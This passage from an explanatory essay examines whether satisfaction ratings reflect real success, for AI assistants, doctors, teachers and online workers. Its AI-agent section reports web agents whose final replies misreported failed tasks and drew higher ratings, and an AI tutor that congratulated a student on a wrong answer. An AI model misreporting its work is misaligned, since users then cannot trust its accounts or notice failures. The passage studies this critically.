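Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar mismatch in existing data from AI tutors, where people had rated the conversations and checked the mathematics. Of 31 conversations rated 8 or more out of 10, 12 (38.7%) had incorrect mathematics.

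In one of them, which was rated 10 out of 10, a student asked how many passes take place if each of 11 players passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, which gives 330 for the whole team. It then told the student that the answer was 165, which counts each pair of players only once and so leaves out half the passes, and congratulated the student.

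This is weaker evidence than the customer-service result. The researchers show that 38.7% is above 20%, their maximum for a sound test, but they do not compare it with the error rate across all 50 tutoring conversations. If most of the 19 conversations with lower ratings had wrong answers, a high rating would have been a somewhat useful sign of a right one. Still, 38.7% is high enough that a student could not safely treat a tutor's high rating as proof of a right answer.

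### Users who later see what happened

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether users still give a high rating after discovering a failure. The researchers tested nine web-browsing AI agents on 74 tasks. Of these, 38 required finding information on live websites, and 36 required taking an action on a copy of a real site, such as ordering food or sending an email. An AI model played each user according to a detailed profile, wrote the request in that person's words and rated the result from 1 to 5. For the tasks that required an action, the simulated user rated the result again after seeing what had actually changed on the site.

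At first, the simulated users judged that the agent had finished the job in 56% of the 800 failed action tasks. After they saw the site, that share fell to 27%, and their average rating of the failed tasks fell from 3.55 to 2.39.

Part of this fall is misleading. Some users had asked the agent to prepare a draft and show it to them before sending anything. When the agent did so, the checking program counted the task as a failure because the agent had sent nothing. Li and colleagues found 138 such cases among the 343 action tasks that an agent completed from the original instruction but failed with a simulated user. The high first ratings in these cases were reasonable because the agent had followed the user's instructions, while the program was checking its work against a request that the user had changed.

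The remaining 205 cases are better evidence. Li and colleagues divided them by whether the agent's final reply accurately described the outcome.

| Agent's final reply | Rating on delivery | Rating after seeing the site |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported the outcome (75 cases) | 3.47 | 2.63 |
| Was accurate (130 cases) | 3.13 | 2.31 |

Simulated users were therefore more satisfied when the agent misreported a failure. This is probably not only because the false report hid the failure from them, since the difference between the two groups barely shrank once the users saw the site, from 0.34 points to 0.32. Agents that misreported the outcome may also have got further with the task, which would please users whether or not they had seen the site. The large fall in both groups after users saw the site is better evidence that ratings depend on what the user knows. Because ratings fell even among users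 who had received an accurate reply, a truthful message may not make a failure as clear as seeing the result does.

These ratings come from an AI model simulating how a person would react. When two people rated a selection of the same results, their ratings matched the simulated user's exactly only about 37% of the time, but were within one point nearly 80% of the time. The simulated users also had an advantage over most real users because they could consult the original instruction, which fully described the desired outcome, when giving their ratings.

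Completing a task did not guarantee satisfaction either. When agents fully completed a task for a user with a profile, 25.9% of the ratings were 3 or lower. The agent may have done what the checklist required but ignored something the user cared about. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models with good task performance did not always meet the needs that simulated users had expressed, such as a request for simpler explanations. A low rating can therefore provide information that an outcome check misses.

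### Students who reported their own failures

A study of real users found a much closer relationship between satisfaction and success. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked college students to use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and report conversations they thought worth reflecting on. For each report, the students supplied the conversation, said what they had been trying to do and how it had gone, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed 194 reports from 25 students.

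The average rating was 4.19, but the researchers classified 45 of the conversations, or about 23%, as failures. Those 45 had an average rating of 3.02, compared with 4.54 for conversations without an observed failure. This gap of 1.52 is large on a five-point scale and shows that satisfaction can reflect task success.

However, some of the gap comes from how Ojewale and colleagues identified failures. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated that it had not met the student's goal, so a low rating could itself contribute to a conversation being counted as a failure. In 11 of the 45 failures, they could identify no particular fault and relied on the student's evident dissatisfaction. Excluding those 11 does not narrow the gap, since the other 34 have an average rating of 2.97, but those 34 also needed some sign of failure from the student.

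The same rule kept hidden failures out of the count. If the T-shirt customer had been one of these students, he would have reported a helpful conversation, rated it 4 or 5 and been placed in the group with no observed failure. The study shows that people who know an assistant has failed them tend to give it lower ratings, but not how often people know when it has failed them.

Average ratings differed by type of failure in a way that fits this reading. They were 2.60 when students had to ask repeatedly without getting a usable answer, and 2.80 when ChatGPT misunderstood the request. Both failures are hard to overlook because the user has to do extra work. Conversations with factual errors averaged higher, at 3.57. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that some of these students had noticed only part of what was wrong. Only seven conversations had factual errors, so this is weak evidence.

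Students also forgave some mistakes they noticed, especially when the rest of the answer was useful. One gave a 4 to a conversation with 16 follow-up exchanges, despite commenting that about 10% of what ChatGPT told them was inaccurate.

### Noticed and unnoticed failures

These results conflict less than they appear to, because ratings fall when users notice a failure and otherwise mostly reflect how the conversation went. How well satisfaction tracks success therefore depends on how many failures users can see before giving a rating.

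Suppose users of two assistants give an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 after a success and 3.0 after a failure they notice. They also give 4.5 after a failure they don't notice, because they think it was a success. The first assistant fails in 20 of 100 conversations, and users notice every failure, so its average is 4.2. The second fails in 40 of 100, but users notice only 5 of those failures, so its average is 4.43. The second assistant fails twice as often but gets the higher rating. The ratings therefore lack relative validity as a measure of success, even though every user answered sincerely.

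A company can get this ranking wrong without anyone intending to deceive. Customers can see the failure when an assistant says it cannot find an order, but if it reports a change it never made, the failure stays hidden at least until the parcel arrives. Customers would also notice a fault more easily if the assistant asked for the same order number four times, or gave up, than if it quietly entered the wrong date.

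Unlike the buyer of a credence good, the T-shirt customer will probably discover the failure, but only after he has answered the survey. A rating given at the end of the chat measures how the service felt, while one given after delivery could also reflect whether he received the right shirt. The student with the wrong total may not discover the error until an exam, and may never discover it if nobody marks the exercise.

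### Student ratings of university teachers

The distinction between visible and hidden results also matters when a human gives the service. Many universities judge teaching using ratings that students give at the end of a course. Students can tell whether a lecturer was clear and approachable, but they are less able to tell how well the course has prepared them for work they have not yet started.

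Scott Carrell and James West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied this at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory introductory courses. At most universities, able or hard-working students may seek out certain teachers, so good results could reflect the students instead of the teaching. Random assignment removes that problem. Students also have the same syllabus and exams and go on to compulsory advanced courses, so the researchers could see how all of them did later.

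Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, but the students of higher-rated professors tended to do worse in later courses. Carrell and West suggest that some professors may have taught closely to the first exam, while others gave students a deeper understanding that helped them only in later courses. Students may also have given lower ratings to professors who demanded more of them. The study covers a single military academy and mainly technical subjects, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

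Other researchers have compared ratings with learning in courses where several teachers teach different groups and all students take the same final exam. If students recognise good teaching, the groups with the best-rated teachers should do best on the exam. Early reviews of these studies reported a moderate relationship between ratings and learning. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalysed the evidence and found that most of this relationship came from small studies, which are more likely to produce large correlations by chance. The larger studies showed little or no relationship, and they concluded that ratings and learning are essentially unrelated.

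This result is bleaker than Carrell and West's, which linked higher ratings to better performance in the current course. Exams differ in what they test, and most of the parallel-group studies lacked random assignment, so stronger students in some groups could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. But students may also have trouble noticing even how much they learned in the current course, because they attend only one class and may enjoy it even if they would have learned more in another.

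## What averaging many ratings can and cannot correct

Universities and hospitals usually average dozens or hundreds of ratings of a teacher or doctor, which removes much of the effect of chance. One patient may have slept badly and another may have just had good news, but their effects on the average tend to cancel out over many patients. Averaging does not remove an influence that pushes most of a doctor's ratings in the same direction. If a doctor's patients all add half a point because he is charming, his average is half a point too high whether 10 or 10,000 of them respond.

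### How many ratings make a reliable average

A standard formula gives the reliability of an average:

reliability = between-unit variance ÷ (between-unit variance + within-unit variance ÷ n)

Variance measures how widely scores are spread. Between-unit variance comes from lasting differences between the units being compared, such as consultations, doctors or hospitals. Within-unit variance comes from disagreement between ratings of the same unit. Averaging n ratings per unit divides the within-unit variance by n, so its contribution shrinks as ratings accumulate, while the between-unit variance stays the same.

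The reliability of 0.77 for Burt and colleagues' four trained raters was calculated with this formula: 1.01 ÷ (1.01 + 1.18 ÷ 4), where 1.01 is the variance between films and 1.18 is the variance between raters of the same film. With ten such raters, the reliability would be about 0.90.

Patients disagree far more about a doctor than these raters did about a film. Roberts, Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care*, analysed ratings from 7,721 patients who had seen one of 105 GPs in 25 English practices. About 92% of the variation in communication scores came from differences between patients of the same doctor and from other unexplained sources. Differences between doctors in the same practice accounted for 6.4%, and differences between practices for 1.8%. Together these lasting differences make up 8.2%, so one patient's rating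 has a reliability of only about 0.08. Averaging ratings from 46 patients raises the reliability to 0.80 (8.2 ÷ (8.2 + 91.9 ÷ 46)), and 27 patients are enough for 0.7.

Chris Salisbury and colleagues had concluded from similar figures that patients' scores were a questionable way to assess an individual doctor, because differences between doctors accounted for so little of the variation in scores. Roberts and colleagues reply that nobody assesses a doctor on one patient's rating. They are right that averaging many patients' scores solves this problem, and all but 10 of the 105 doctors in their study had at least 46 scores.

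Results from Norway are similar. *Identifying patient and provider determinants of primary care experiences and outcomes* (Bjertnæs, Rijken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people with chronic conditions who were registered with 118 GPs. Differences between GPs accounted for 9.1% of the variation in patients' scores for their GP, and averaging about 50 answers per GP gave a reliability of 0.83. When much the same patients rated their trust in the health system as a whole, the reliability was only 0.46. A GP has less influence over that rating, so it distinguishes less well between GPs.

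The number of ratings needed depends on the question and on how much the providers differ. *Extended opening hours and patient experience of general practice in England* reports that an average of 113 responses per practice gave most measures in the 2013–14 GP Patient Survey a reliability of at least 0.85. But *Does an “EZ” Survey Improve the Data Quality of the Consumer Assessment*, which compared two versions of a CAHPS survey about doctors, found that on the standard version coordination of care had a reliability of 0.08 and every other measure had a reliability of zero. The providers may still have differed in quality, but those answers could not have been used to rank them.

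### A simulation with 100 doctors

Burt and colleagues found only a weak correlation between patients' and trained raters' scores for single consultations, but used a simulation to show that average scores could correlate much more strongly. They simulated 100 doctors who differed in skill but each performed consistently from one consultation to the next. The researchers drew each doctor's patient scores at random from a range whose top was always 100 and whose bottom rose with the doctor's skill. A poor doctor could therefore get anything from a very low score to a perfect one, while a good doctor got only high scores.

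With one patient per doctor, the correlation between skill and patient scores was weak. Averaging the scores of 30 patients per doctor raised it to .97, and averaging 100 raised it further.

Suppose a poor doctor's patients give scores spread evenly between 20 and 100, and a good doctor's patients give scores spread evenly between 80 and 100. If one patient rates each doctor, the poor doctor gets the higher score about one time in eight. Over the long run, the poor doctor averages 60 and the good doctor averages 90. With 30 ratings each, the poor doctor's average will usually fall within about 8 points of 60 and the good doctor's within about 2 points of 90, so the poor doctor will almost never have the higher average.

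The result depends on the assumption that all doctors with the same skill draw their scores from the same range. No doctor in the simulation has unusual charm or unusually forgiving patients, so none consistently scores higher than his skill warrants. Burt and colleagues say the simulation is only an illustration, but they also write that it confirms that patient scores, if there are enough of them, will correlate strongly with trained raters' judgements. The simulation cannot confirm this because they built that relationship into it.

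Their films could not test the assumption either, because no doctor appeared in more than two of them. The assumption may also be wrong, because patients' past dealings with a doctor or practice could raise or lower most of that doctor's scores.

### What happens when the bias lasts

Two invented groups of doctors show how much depends on this assumption. In both groups, the doctors' quality has a variance of 1. In the first group, everything else that affects a rating is chance, with a variance of 9. In the second, chance has a variance of 8, and the remaining 1 is a lasting bias, an amount by which a particular doctor's ratings are always too high or too low. The bias has no connection with the doctor's quality. The correlation between a doctor's average rating and his quality is:

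correlation = √[quality variance ÷ (quality variance + bias variance + chance variance ÷ n)]

With one rating per doctor, quality accounts for a tenth of the total variance in both groups, so the correlation between ratings and quality is √0.1, or .32. The two groups' correlations diverge as the number of ratings grows.

| Ratings per doctor | Correlation with quality: chance only | Correlation with quality: lasting bias | Reliability: chance only | Reliability: lasting bias |
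|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .32 | .32 | .10 | .20 |
| 10 | .73 | .60 | .53 | .71 |
| 30 | .88 | .66 | .77 | .88 |
| 100 | .96 | .69 | .92 | .96 |
| Unlimited | 1 | .71 | 1 | 1 |

If quality and scores follow bell curves, a patient who compares two doctors with 30 ratings each and picks the one with the higher average will get the better doctor 84% of the time in the first group and 73% in the second. More ratings could not raise the second figure above 75%.

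The biased ratings are also more reliable, because the formula for reliability counts every lasting difference between doctors, whether or not it comes from their skill. A manager who checked only the reliability of 30 ratings would trust the second group's biased ratings more, since their reliability is 0.88 and the first group's is 0.77.

The size of the bias in this example is arbitrary. If its variance were 0.25 instead of 1, the correlation could rise as high as .89. It could also rise higher if charming doctors tended to be more skilled, because charm would then be partly a sign of skill. A hospital cannot determine which of these cases applies from a weak correlation for single ratings, so it cannot use that correlation to judge how far to trust its averages.

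### Charm and long relationships

Doctors bring their personalities to every consultation, so if patients in Paraguay were responding to a sunny personality, as David Evans suspected, those doctors' averages would stay high however many patients answered. That effect is a bias only when a hospital uses the average to judge something other than how patients experienced the visit.

Roberts and colleagues' results suggest that liking a doctor does not raise every rating a patient gives. Differences between doctors in the same practice explained only 0.3% of the variation in ratings of how clean the building was, and 0.5% for how helpful the receptionists were. If patients who liked their doctor had rated everything higher, these ratings would have varied more from doctor to doctor. Liking could still raise the doctor's own ratings for listening and explaining.

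Long relationships may also raise a doctor's average. Bjertnæs and colleagues found that patients who had been on their GP's list for more years reported better experiences with the GP, after adjusting for age, income, chronic conditions and other characteristics. The study cannot show why. GPs may give better care to patients they have known for years, in which case the higher scores are deserved, or patients who disliked their GP may have left. Whatever the reason, a doctor who has just opened a practice has no long-standing patients to raise her average.

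### Adjusting for the mix of patients

Some doctors also have patients who give higher scores for the same care, and researchers try to correct for this with case-mix adjustment. *Do effects of common case-mix adjusters on patient experiences vary* defines it as correcting for characteristics that may influence patients' answers and for which the provider should not be held accountable. Age is a common example, because older patients tend to be more positive.

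Suppose patients over 65 rate the same care 10 points higher than younger patients do. At clinic A, older patients give an average rating of 80 and younger ones 70. At clinic B, the averages are 84 and 74, so B does better with both groups. But 80% of A's patients are over 65, compared with 20% of B's. A's overall average is 78 and B's is 76, so the worse clinic appears to be ahead. Case-mix adjustment estimates what each clinic would have scored with the same mix of patients. If half were over 65, A would score 75 and B would score 79.

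Differences between groups of patients can be large. Skyrud, Bjertnæs and Norman (2026), in *Case-mix adjustments of patient reported experience measures in general practice*, analysed 59,193 Norwegian patients' answers about their GPs, on scales from 0 to 100. After adjustment for other characteristics, patients aged 80 or over scored the practice 8.4 points higher than patients under 50 did. Patients born in Africa, Asia or South America scored access 14.4 points lower than patients born in Norway did.

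The adjustment had a much smaller effect on comparisons between municipalities, which were what the researchers cared about. It generally moved a municipality's average by half a point to two points. Adjusting for age alone reversed the order of fewer than 2% of pairs of municipalities, on average across the six measures. A municipality combines the patients of many doctors, so the mix of patients varies less between municipalities than between practices. Skyrud and colleagues note that an English study found larger effects on practices' scores.

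Roberts and colleagues calculated that 36 ratings per doctor would give a reliability of 0.8 before adjusting for patients' age, sex, ethnicity and health. After adjustment, 46 were needed. Some of the consistent differences between doctors' ratings came from differences in their patients, and the unadjusted figure counted these as real differences between doctors.

Some surveys have no method for case-mix adjustment. Friedberg, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Associations Between Person-Centered Primary Care Measure Score, Potential Case-Mix Adjustment Variables*, point out that one primary care measure had none, although people had suggested that a Massachusetts insurer use it as a basis for paying doctors.

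### What case-mix adjustment leaves in and takes out

Adjusting ratings can correct only for patient characteristics that someone has recorded, and a reluctance to criticise is not one of them. It also does not remove the effect of a doctor's charm on the ratings, because charm is not a patient characteristic.

Adjustment can also remove real differences in care, because it attributes a group's lower scores to the group itself rather than to the care it received. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding negative feedback from South Asian patients*, point out that minority patients may give lower scores either because they get worse care or because they answer surveys differently. If immigrants received worse care in every Norwegian municipality, adjusting for country of birth would still make the comparison between municipalities fairer, but the adjusted scores would no longer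 show that immigrants received worse care. Groenewegen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Case-mix adjustments for patient reported experience and outcome measures in primary care*, warn that adjustment may hide room for improvement in this way.

Skyrud and colleagues checked whether the effect of each patient characteristic on scores varied widely between municipalities. If the gap between immigrants and other patients had been wide in some places and absent in others, local services might have been causing it, and adjusting scores for immigrant status would have excused them. They found no variation large enough to rule out adjustment. However, they stress that this does not make the gap acceptable, since all municipalities may be failing the same patients.

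It is particularly hard to adjust ratings fairly for patients' health. Sicker patients tend to report worse experiences, so a doctor who treats many of them may be underrated without an adjustment. But a doctor who manages diabetes badly will also end up with sicker patients, and the adjustment would raise that doctor's score too. Skyrud and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of long-term conditions but not for patients' ratings of their own health. Roberts and colleagues did include self-rated health.

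It is easier to decide whether to adjust ratings for characteristics of the hospital. Cancer patients in London report poorer experiences than those elsewhere in England, but *Do Differential Response Rates to Patient Surveys Between Organizations* advises against adjusting for a hospital's location, because that would remove true differences in the quality of care from the scores without improving care for patients.

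### Averages that hide individual doctors

Averaging can also hide important differences between people. The national GP Patient Survey publishes one communication score for each practice. To find out how much this conceals differences between doctors in the same practice, Roberts and colleagues recruited 15 practices from the lowest-scoring quarter, five from the middle and five from the highest quarter, then collected separate scores for each participating doctor.

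Communication scores varied much more between doctors in the same practice than between practices. Practices with lower averages tended to have more variation between their doctors' scores (r = −.505). Patients rated some doctors in these practices as highly for communication as those in the high-scoring practices, where nearly all the doctors scored well.

In a hypothetical practice, four doctors score 92, 90, 88 and 62, for an average of 83. Another practice has the same average because all four of its doctors score 83. A patient who avoids the first practice may miss an excellent doctor, and one who joins it may get the doctor who scored 62. The average also penalises the three good doctors and partly hides the fourth's low score.

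Roberts and colleagues suggest using practice scores as a first screen, then surveying the patients of individual doctors in low-scoring practices. This would cost less than surveying every doctor's patients, but it works only if high-scoring practices have few or no poor communicators. The study offers limited evidence of that, since only 24 of the doctors came from the five practices in the highest quarter. The scarcity of low-scoring doctors in those practices is also partly arithmetical, because a practice can average close to 100 only if all its doctors do. A practice with a good but not outstanding average could still include one poor doctor among several excellent ones, and the researchers say they would need a much larger sample to set a reliable threshold for screening.

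The results for cleanliness were the reverse. Practices accounted for 10.6% of the variation and doctors for almost none, so a single score for the practice hides almost no difference between doctors. Whether to average ratings by doctor or by practice depends on which of them controls what patients are rating.

### What the survey researchers defend

Burt and colleagues would use averages from enough patients to compare doctors. They would also trust a relatively low average as a sign of poor performance, but not a high one as proof that all is well, because in their films a patient's low score was a better guide to performance than a high one.

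Suppose patients always give a good consultation 90 out of 100. Half of them also give a poor one 90, and the other half give it 50, so poor consultations average 70. A doctor who averages 70 must be communicating poorly nearly all the time, but one can average 85, between "good" and "very good" on the researchers' scale, even though a quarter of his consultations are poor.

A doctor's low average still needs checking before anyone acts on it. She may have few ratings, many patients from groups that give lower scores, or patients who hardly know her. None of these possibilities justifies ignoring the score.

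Rebecca Anhang Price and Marc Elliott go further in their RAND commentary, defending the publication of patients' scores and their use in helping to set providers' pay. They regard patients' experience as an essential part of the quality of care. They think good surveys ask about specific things a provider can change, such as whether the doctor communicated in a way the patient understood. They want every provider to use the same standardised survey, because quicker or customised ones cannot support fair comparisons. They argue that case-mix adjustment gives providers less reason to avoid patients who seem likely to rate them badly.

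Anhang Price and Elliott's argument doesn't require the scores to be valid in absolute terms, because they propose using them to compare providers and to complement other measures of quality. The leniency of most patients therefore doesn't refute it. A stronger objection is that some providers receive more undeserved marks than others. Anhang Price and Elliott reply that case-mix adjustment can estimate how providers would score if they all served the same patients, but it corrects only for the patient characteristics it includes. A young doctor who takes over a much-loved colleague's patients may for years score lower than he did, and adjusting for the patients' age, education and health would not correct the difference.

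## What happens when pay and reputation depend on ratings

Anhang Price and Elliott recommend that part of providers' pay depend on patients' scores. That gives providers a reason to raise their scores by whatever means work, so scores that were once a good guide to quality may stop being so. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 work on monetary policy that statistical relationships tend to collapse once officials rely on them for control.

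In a hypothetical clinic, doctors who give patients more time make better diagnoses and get higher ratings, so the ratings are a fair guide to quality. The clinic then offers a bonus to every doctor who averages 4.8 out of 5. A doctor who averages 4.6 could earn it by spending longer with each patient, which would improve her care. She could instead prescribe antibiotics to everyone who wants them, which would please patients but might harm them, or give the form only to patients who look happy. Longer appointments would demand the most of her. If the hurried doctors choose the easier methods, they will overtake the careful ones in the ratings, which will no longer show who takes time with patients.

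Goodhart's law describes only a risk. Rewarding better ratings can do good if the easiest way to get them is to provide better service.

### Antibiotics and five-star reviews

Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics do not work against them. Antibiotics can also cause side effects such as severe diarrhoea, and overusing them helps bacteria become resistant. Many patients ask for antibiotics anyway, so a doctor may have to choose between pleasing a patient and treating her properly.

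Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction*, studied 8,437 consultations on an American telemedicine service. According to KPBS's *Patients Give Doctors High Marks For Prescribing Antibiotics For Common Sniffles* (2018), 66% of the patients received an antibiotic, about twice the rate that a paediatrician not involved in the study considered appropriate. About 90% of patients who received an antibiotic gave five stars, compared with 86% of those prescribed another medicine and 72% of those prescribed nothing. The rating was more strongly associated with what was prescribed than with any other factor.

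Some doctors prescribed antibiotics in 19% of these consultations and others in 90%, according to NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018), a commentary by the physician Paul Sax. The correlation between doctors' prescribing rates and their satisfaction ratings was 0.41. No doctor in the lower half for prescribing reached the top quarter for satisfaction, and almost all of those in the top tenth for satisfaction prescribed antibiotics more than 75% of the time.

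Patients on the service could see doctors' ratings, and the researchers say patients often distinguished between a 4.7 and a 4.9. A patient who chose the highest-rated doctor was therefore likely to get one who prescribed antibiotics freely. These choices would send more business to heavy prescribers even if no doctor had ever written a prescription to get a better rating.

Martinez and colleagues found that the service rewarded doctors for giving patients antibiotics, but the study does not show that ratings caused the prescribing. Doctors who prescribe readily may also be more agreeable in other ways, and some of the patients who received antibiotics needed them. Doctors also have other reasons to overprescribe, since writing a prescription is easier than explaining why a patient doesn't need one. The paediatrician pointed out to KPBS that overprescribing is routine in most care settings.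 To measure the effect of ratings, researchers would have to compare how doctors prescribe with and without ratings.

The reward for prescribing antibiotics appears much smaller in English general practice. In *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care in England* (2015), Ashworth, White and colleagues compared practices' antibiotic prescribing with their GP Patient Survey results. The conference version, *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care*, covers 7,800 practices and reports that, of 13 prescribing measures, antibiotic volume best predicted overall satisfaction. But after adjustment for the kind of patients and practice, a practice that prescribed 25% fewer antibiotics could expect satisfaction scores only 0.5% to 1.0% lower.

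That difference would still lower a practice's national ranking by three to six percentile points, because so many practices have nearly the same score. The drop would therefore look larger to a practice manager who watches the ranking than to one who watches the score. The researchers had only averages for each practice, so they could not tell whether the dissatisfied patients were the ones who had gone without antibiotics.

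Trials give more direct evidence about individual patients. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* describes three trials that compared an immediate prescription with a delayed one, which patients use only if they do not get better. In one trial, 77% of patients with a delayed prescription were satisfied, compared with 91% of those with an immediate one. In the other two, satisfaction was 93% with a delayed prescription and 96% with an immediate one, and 96% and 94% respectively. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. These trials may understate the effect of a refusal, because patients with a delayed prescription could still get an antibiotic.

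Patients' satisfaction seems to depend a great deal on what they hoped for. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome*, a study of people with acute coughs in several countries, 95% were satisfied with the consultation. Going without antibiotics lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for them. Their odds of being satisfied were 0.39 times as high if the doctor did not prescribe any. The doctors were very poor at guessing which patients were satisfied (kappa 0.04). A doctor who prescribes to avoid disappointing people will therefore often give antibiotics to patients who would have been content without them.

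Satisfied patients may also believe that the antibiotic cured them. *Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough in a Chinese primary care* found that patients who received antibiotics had 2.8 times the odds of higher satisfaction. They reported recovering in 6.1 days on average, compared with 8.3 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The antibiotics may have helped some of them, so the higher ratings do not prove that patients were rewarding useless treatment.

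### Refusing without losing the rating

Doctors who prescribe fewer antibiotics do not always get lower ratings. Healio's *Pediatricians less likely than non-pediatricians to prescribe antibiotics via telemedicine* (2019) describes a study of 12,842 telemedicine consultations for children's respiratory infections. Parents showed the usual preference for antibiotics, giving five stars after 93.4% of consultations that ended with an antibiotic and 80.8% of those that did not. But paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and still had 1.5 times the odds of a five-star rating.

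The paediatricians' consultations were about a minute longer, and one of the researchers suggested that they used the time to reassure parents. This fits with CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019), which reports that longer consultations went with better ratings only when the doctor did not prescribe an antibiotic. In those consultations, every extra six seconds raised the odds of five stars by 3%. If that holds over a whole minute, the share of five-star ratings would rise from 80.8% to about 85%, roughly a third of the way to the share for consultations that ended with an antibiotic. Paediatricians may also have explained things better or earned more trust because of their specialty, so time may not be the whole reason.

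*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) analyses 47,695 rated consultations at a company that trains its doctors and nurses, partly through role-play demonstrations, to explain why a patient doesn't need antibiotics. The patients were adults who had bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection and no other condition that might call for antibiotics.

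| | Martinez and colleagues | Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations ending with an antibiotic | 66% | 15% |
| Five stars after an antibiotic | 90% | 97.7% |
| Five stars after another prescription | 86% | 95.6% |
| Five stars after no prescription | 72% | 92.4% |

The gap in five-star ratings between visits that ended with an antibiotic and those that ended with no prescription fell from 18 percentage points in the earlier study to about 5 in this one. Patients still preferred antibiotics almost as strongly. Before adjustment for other factors, the odds of five stars were about 3.5 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription in the earlier study, and 3.4 times as high in the later one. The percentage-point gap shrank because so many patients in the later study were satisfied overall.

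Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences matter. Patients gave an average of 4.97 stars after an antibiotic, 4.93 after another medicine and 4.83 after no prescription. The 0.14-star gap between an antibiotic and no prescription could matter on a website where patients distinguish between 4.7 and 4.9. But a doctor who replaced an antibiotic with a cough medicine or nasal spray would lose only about 0.03 stars. Some of those medicines may have relieved symptoms, and others may have been a safer way than an antibiotic to avoid sending the patient away with nothing. The study did not assess whether patients needed them.

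It also had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so the training may not be the reason for the high ratings. The consultations took place in 2021 and 2022, when telemedicine attracted a broader range of patients, and they covered fewer illnesses than the earlier study. Some doctors may have recorded a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, when they wanted to prescribe an antibiotic, and the researchers left those consultations out.

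The review *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care* describes a trial of a programme to reduce antibiotic prescribing. In the programme group, 76.3% of patients were at least very satisfied, compared with 63.2% in the comparison group. Doctors can therefore prescribe more carefully and still please more patients. But patients may be worse off in other ways, because in another trial in the review, people whose doctors had received communication training took longer to recover.

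Martinez's team proposed leaving ratings of visits for respiratory infections out of doctors' overall scores. Doctors would then no longer be rewarded for prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, but they would also get no credit for explaining a refusal well.

### Medicare's pain questions

Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older and disabled people, bases part of hospitals' payment on several measures of quality, including results from the HCAHPS patient survey. According to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*, the survey used to ask patients whether they had needed medicine for pain, how often their pain was "well controlled", and how often staff did "everything they could" to help with it. Doctors feared that hospitals would try to raise their scores by giving patients more opioids, which can cause addiction and fatal overdoses.

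The question about doing "everything they could" could easily have this effect, because a surgeon who has good reasons to refuse a stronger drug can seem to the patient to be holding something back. The question about pain control is close to an experience report, but it could create the same pressure. Asking about events does not protect a survey from Goodhart's law if a harmful treatment makes the desired event more frequent.

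Medical Economics credits the American Medical Association with persuading CMS to act. The American Hospital Association says it had also urged CMS to stop using the questions to set payments while the agency examined the concern (AHA, 2016).

In November 2016, CMS (2016) announced that it would remove the pain questions from the payment formula "to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications". It also said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions had affected prescribing. The change applied to payments from the 2018 financial year, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. CMS still regarded pain control as part of good care, and said it was testing new questions about how staff communicate with patients about pain. It planned to keep publishing the old results, so they could still affect hospitals' reputations.

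CMS therefore acted on a plausible risk, without knowing that harm had occurred. Its statement means only that it knew of no proof that the questions had increased opioid prescribing; they may still have done so. CMS also ran both the survey and the payment scheme, so it was not a neutral judge. Any effect would have been hard to detect, because Medicare applied the scheme to most general hospitals at once, leaving few similar hospitals for comparison.

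Ratings may affect prescribing less in hospitals than in telemedicine. A hospital's HCAHPS score combines hundreds of patients' answers, so prescribing an opioid to please one patient barely changes the hospital's payment and may not change the doctor's own pay at all. A telemedicine doctor, by contrast, receives a star rating under her own name minutes after refusing an antibiotic. However, hospital managers can pass the pressure on by showing each doctor her own scores or tying bonuses to them.

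### Why ratings on platforms keep rising

Providers on many online platforms depend on ratings for their income much more directly than hospitals do. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and graphic design. When a job ends, the employer rates the worker from one to five stars on six aspects, including skill and communication, and future employers can see the result. Over six years, the share of workers receiving a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85%. The researchers found similar increases on four other online marketplaces.

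Public ratings might have risen because workers were better, so Filippas and colleagues compared them with private feedback that the website collected from employers for ten months. Neither the worker nor future employers could see this feedback. Average private scores fell during that time, while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four stars or more in public. Almost no employers praised a worker privately but gave a bad rating publicly.

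Filippas and colleagues also used employers' written comments to study the full six years. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. If a comment that once came with four stars later came with five, employers had lowered their standards. The comments did become more favourable, which suggests some real improvement, but the stars rose much more. The researchers attribute more than half of the increase to lower standards. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at 35% to 45% or more. Both estimates would be too low if employers had also begun to write kinder comments about the same work.

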